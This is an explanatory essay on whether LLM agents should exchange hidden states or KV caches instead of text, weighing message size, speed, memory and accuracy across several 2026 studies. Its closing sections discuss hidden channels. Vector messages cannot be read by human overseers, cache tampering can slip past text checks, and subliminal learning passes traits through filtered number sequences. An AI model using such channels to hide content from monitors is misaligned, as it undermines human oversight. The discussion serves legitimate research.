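A developer that can connect its own models through their internal states still has to decide when this is worth doing. These states are vectors, which take up far more space than words, so the choice depends on what the models gain from the extra data.

### How large the messages are

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), so each token conveys at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17, bits. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many as a token.

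The cache is even larger. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 32 layers for this model, each with eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token.

| Message from Llama 3.1 8B | One token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 bits | 2.1 kilobytes |
| Hidden states from one layer | 8.2 kilobytes | 8.2 megabytes |
| KV cache | 131 kilobytes | 131 megabytes |

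The size of a cache depends on the model's design as well as its number of parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, but only 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which stores its keys and values in compressed form. In Qwen3.6-27B, only one layer in four has an ordinary KV cache, and the others keep a recurrent state whose size doesn't grow with the text. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that the model's KV cache takes 65.5 kilobytes per token, half as much as that of the much smaller Llama 8B.

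### Why size is not information

Liu's survey compares the 17 bits of a token with the raw capacity of a hidden state and concludes that text compresses the state by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But capacity is only an upper limit on what a message contains. The input text and the weights determine the cache, apart from tiny rounding differences. There are 128,256ⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so a given model can produce at most that many caches of that length, and identifying one takes at most 17n bits. The 131-megabyte cache for 1,000 tokens therefore contains at most 2.1 kilobytes of information that another copy of the model lacks.

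This limit also applies to the latent thoughts in LatentMAS, because they too follow from the text and the weights. Receiving the cache saves the copy from having to compute it.

A different model can't recreate the sender's cache, because it has different weights. The cache may include things the sender learned in training, such as the country a landmark is in, so it could give the receiver information that the input text doesn't. But it can add only what the receiver doesn't already know, and a sentence may be enough to supply that.

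### What text leaves out

A single word omits the probabilities of the alternatives. The sender could transmit all 128,256 probabilities, but at 16 bits each they would take up 257 kilobytes per position, which is more than the cache takes up. The last hidden state determines the same probabilities in 8 kilobytes, provided the receiver has the sender's output matrix. A hidden state is therefore an efficient way to send a whole distribution, though a few words are more efficient if only two or three options matter.

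Text also omits some of the sender's intermediate results. Hernandez and colleagues, cited by Ramesh and Li, found that by about halfway through a model, the vectors for a person or place also reflect facts that the prompt doesn't mention. Simple classifiers that predict such properties from hidden states work best around the middle layers and worse near the end. In a sentence about the Acropolis, for example, the middle layers may represent Greece even if the next token is a full stop.

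The most practical loss with text is that the sender has to decide what to mention. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) gave three agents different Wikipedia pages, each at least 40,000 tokens long, and had them report to a fourth. One question was what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest US states. Although the reporting agents knew the question, their written reports contained only 85–91% of the facts needed for the answers. One missing elevation makes the whole answer wrong, so small omissions had a large effect.

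### Compute and delay

The sender has to generate text one token at a time, while the receiver can read all the tokens in parallel. Ramesh and Li calculate that sending a single hidden state takes far less computation than sending a text message, but their formulas assume that a model reprocesses its whole prompt for every token it writes. Ordinary software avoids this by keeping a KV cache.

With a cache, the reduction in computation is smaller. Suppose two 32-layer models each read a 500-token prompt, the sender writes a 100-token message and the receiver writes a 100-token answer. The sender processes 600 tokens and the receiver 700, or 1,300 in total. If the sender instead transmits one hidden state from layer 26, it does the equivalent of processing about 406 tokens, and the receiver processes 600. Ignoring attention and the output step, this reduces computation by 23%. It may reduce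 the time by a larger percentage, because the sender would have generated the 100-token message one token at a time.

Sending a state also takes time, and Liu gives the condition for it to pay off:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

Here S is the message size and B is the connection speed. The other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, translate the state and insert it into the receiver.

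Suppose one copy of Llama 3.1 8B has read a 32,000-token contract that a second copy also needs. Assume the second copy can read 10,000 tokens per second and other delays are negligible. The two connection speeds below come from a comparison by Rossi and colleagues.

| Connection | Send the cache | Send the text and read it again |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink between graphics cards (450 gigabytes per second) | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
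| Wi-Fi (300 megabits per second) | 112 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Sending the cache is much faster than sending text within one machine, but much slower over Wi-Fi. The two methods take the same time when the connection speed equals the cache size per token multiplied by the number of tokens the receiver can process per second. In this example, that speed is 1.3 gigabytes per second, regardless of the contract's length.

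Models with smaller caches have a lower break-even speed. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that the caches of conventional models are so large that the machines that process prompts and the machines that generate answers have to share one very fast network. For newer hybrid models with smaller caches, it proposes sending the caches of long prompts between data centres over ordinary Ethernet.

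The contract already existed as text, but many messages have to be written first. Rossi and colleagues' three agents, running Qwen3 8B on a single graphics card, took a median of 73 seconds to read their pages and write their reports. Sending a state that the agents have already computed could avoid the writing time. The advantage shrinks when messages are short, as in Rossi and colleagues' example of an agent that spends most of its time editing files and running tests, then returns a brief message.

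### Memory and storage

A receiver has to hold the caches it gets in memory. For Llama 3 8B, the cache of a 128,000-token text takes 16.8 gigabytes, about as much as the model's own weights. Caches from several agents add up. If the agents divide a text because it is too long for one model, sending all their caches to one receiver recreates the problem. On every question in Rossi and colleagues' experiment, the three full caches left Qwen3 8B too little room to write an answer.

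The gap is even larger for long-term storage. *KV-LTM* (2026) considers personal assistants that would keep their caches as a memory of past conversations. At 30,000 tokens a day, the caches of Llama 3.1 8B would take up 1.44 terabytes in a year. The same conversations would take up about 23 megabytes as token IDs, although the assistant would have to process them again before using them.

### Sending less of the cache

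Three studies from 2026 found that a small part of a cache can be as useful as the whole, at least on some tasks. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) shortened the messages in LatentMAS. Its method keeps the parts of each prompt's cache that the sender's latent thoughts attended to most, 10–20% of the total. It then summarizes anything in the discarded values that the retained ones can't express, and adds the summary to each retained value.

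Qwen3-4B scored 59.7% on the programming test MBPP-Plus with the shortened cache and 58.2% with the full one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 34.0% with the shortened cache and 39.3% with the full one. Li and colleagues suggest that factual questions need every detail of the prompt, while extra context can be a distraction in programming. Sending none of the prompt's cache gave the best programming score, 61.7%, and the worst GPQA score, 29.8%. The method cut the amount of prompt cache sent by a factor of 4.7, but running time rose by up to 5% because all the agents were on one machine, with no slow connection where sending less would save time.

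In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) send the cache of a single layer. To choose the layer, they record the receiver's final hidden states when it has the full cache, then give it one layer's cache at a time and pick the layer whose cache changes those states least. They make this choice once per model, using 350 questions. The messages were 28 to 36 times smaller than full caches and gave higher accuracy, by as much as 23 points. Accuracy was comparable to what text messages achieved, and higher on several tests.

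In both studies, every agent also received the question. Earlier audits of LatentMAS found that on tests like these, a cache from a different question often worked as well as the correct one, and that in one case any cache lowered the score. A smaller message might therefore do better simply because it interferes less. Zhang and colleagues' method also changes how the sender produces its latent thoughts, so message size may not be the only reason for the gain.

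Rossi and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because the receiver never saw the Wikipedia pages. In their method, CacheBack, the sender reads its pages and then processes the receiver's question, and the system selects the positions that the question attends to most. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on 50 questions, with the median time per question in brackets. All 50 questions ran at once, so the times include waiting.

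| Model | Written reports | Every position | One position in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 41 (612 s) | did not fit | 46 (131 s) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 39 (1,537 s) | 44 (1,041 s) | 56 (244 s) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52 (603 s) | 62 (363 s) | 58 (193 s) |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 39 (131 s) | did not fit | 45 (75 s) |

The selected positions beat written reports in all four model families, though with 50 questions the margin of error is wide. Selection helped Ministral and slightly hurt Gemma compared with sending every position. The choice of positions mattered, since Qwen's score fell from 46% to 23% when Rossi and colleagues used an unrelated question to make the selection. Keeping only one position in 128 was too few for every model, and scores ranged from 15% to 30%.

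CacheBack's messages are close to text. For each selected token, it sends the input embedding rather than the cache, and the receiver processes it again. A receiver with the same weights can look up that embedding from the token ID, so sending IDs instead would make the message 75 times smaller without losing information. Apart from 40 latent thoughts per sender, the message consists of excerpts from the original pages. Written reports may have done worse mainly because they were slow to write and left things out. A system that picked the same excerpts and sent them as ordinary text would probably do nearly as well.

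### Mixing text and vectors

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, divide each message into two parts. The sender first produces six latent vectors, which stand in for its explanation, and then writes its answer in words. Training has two stages:

1. A single model learns to produce such messages. It also learns to write out the full explanation, and the training pulls its hidden states just before the answer towards the ones it has after that explanation.
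2. Copies of the model discuss questions with each other, so that they learn to use vectors they didn't produce themselves.

Mou and colleagues tested groups of three Llama 3.2 1B agents, which discussed each question over two rounds. They trained two other versions on the same data, one that used only text and one that exchanged only vectors until the final answer. The table shows averages over eight sets of 300 questions.

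| Messages | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors only | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |
| Vectors and a written answer | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |

The mixture was 1.7 points more accurate than vectors alone and almost as accurate as text, in about a quarter of the time. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. Mou and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed the written answers from the first round for the model trained on mixed messages. Accuracy fell to 50.3%, and 6% of the final answers were in the wrong format.

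The written answers also let these agents work with others that communicate only in text. Accuracy stayed stable when Mou and colleagues added up to a moderate amount of random noise to the vectors. They credit the written answers, but the receivers might also not have depended much on the vectors. They tested only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would benefit in the same way.

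### What text has in its favour

Text works between any two language models through interfaces that companies already sell, and it stays usable when either model changes. An assistant that stored its memories as text could pass them to its successor, while one that stored only caches might have to discard them or fit a translator to convert them for the new model.

People can also read text. If an agent reports the wrong departure time for a ferry, someone can find the message where the error first appeared, correct it and rerun the later steps. With vectors, they would need a tool to turn them back into words. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that generates text alongside the latent thoughts, but this text is not the message and might leave out whatever caused the mistake.

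The same problem affects security. Liu cites a study by Brito and Baquero in which text-only checks missed changes someone had made to a cache. A digital signature can reveal that a message changed in transit, but not that the sender included something harmful. Liu recommends sending a short written statement with the vectors, and warns that a system has to check that the two agree. HyLaT provides a written answer of this kind, but the explanation behind it remains hidden.

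When agents exchange text, people can sample the messages, search them and ask another model to check them, without first having to interpret vectors. But people can still miss a lot, because a group of thousands of agents can write far more than anyone will read, and a clear message may not give the real reasons for a decision.

### Signals that readers miss

Even readable text can contain information that people don't notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they trained another model, the student, on the numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

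*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced much of this to a single direction in the models' hidden states. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's states in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers shifts the student's states in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The effect on the numbers seems to be largely specific to the model. Adding a model's own direction for a trait usually made it better at predicting numbers written by a copy of itself with that trait. But when the numbers came from Qwen, adding OLMo's direction made OLMo worse at predicting them.

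A shared origin helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, then compared the probability each student gave that animal with the probabilities from a control group. In small Pythia models, 97% of students exceeded every control student when they shared the teacher's starting model, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% exceeded every control student, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

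Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Counting the numbers might therefore reveal a difference that someone reading the sequences would miss.

Sharing the teacher's starting model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, rather than only the tokens it chose. Preferences then also passed between different models, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage. Ordinary text omits these probabilities, so a channel that restores them may also pass on traits that nobody meant to send.

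These experiments show that text can pass on a trait even after every visible reference to it is removed, especially when the model that writes the text and the model that learns from it have a common origin. But all these students changed because they were trained on the teacher's output, often on thousands of examples, so the experiments don't show that a model picks up such traits by reading a message once.
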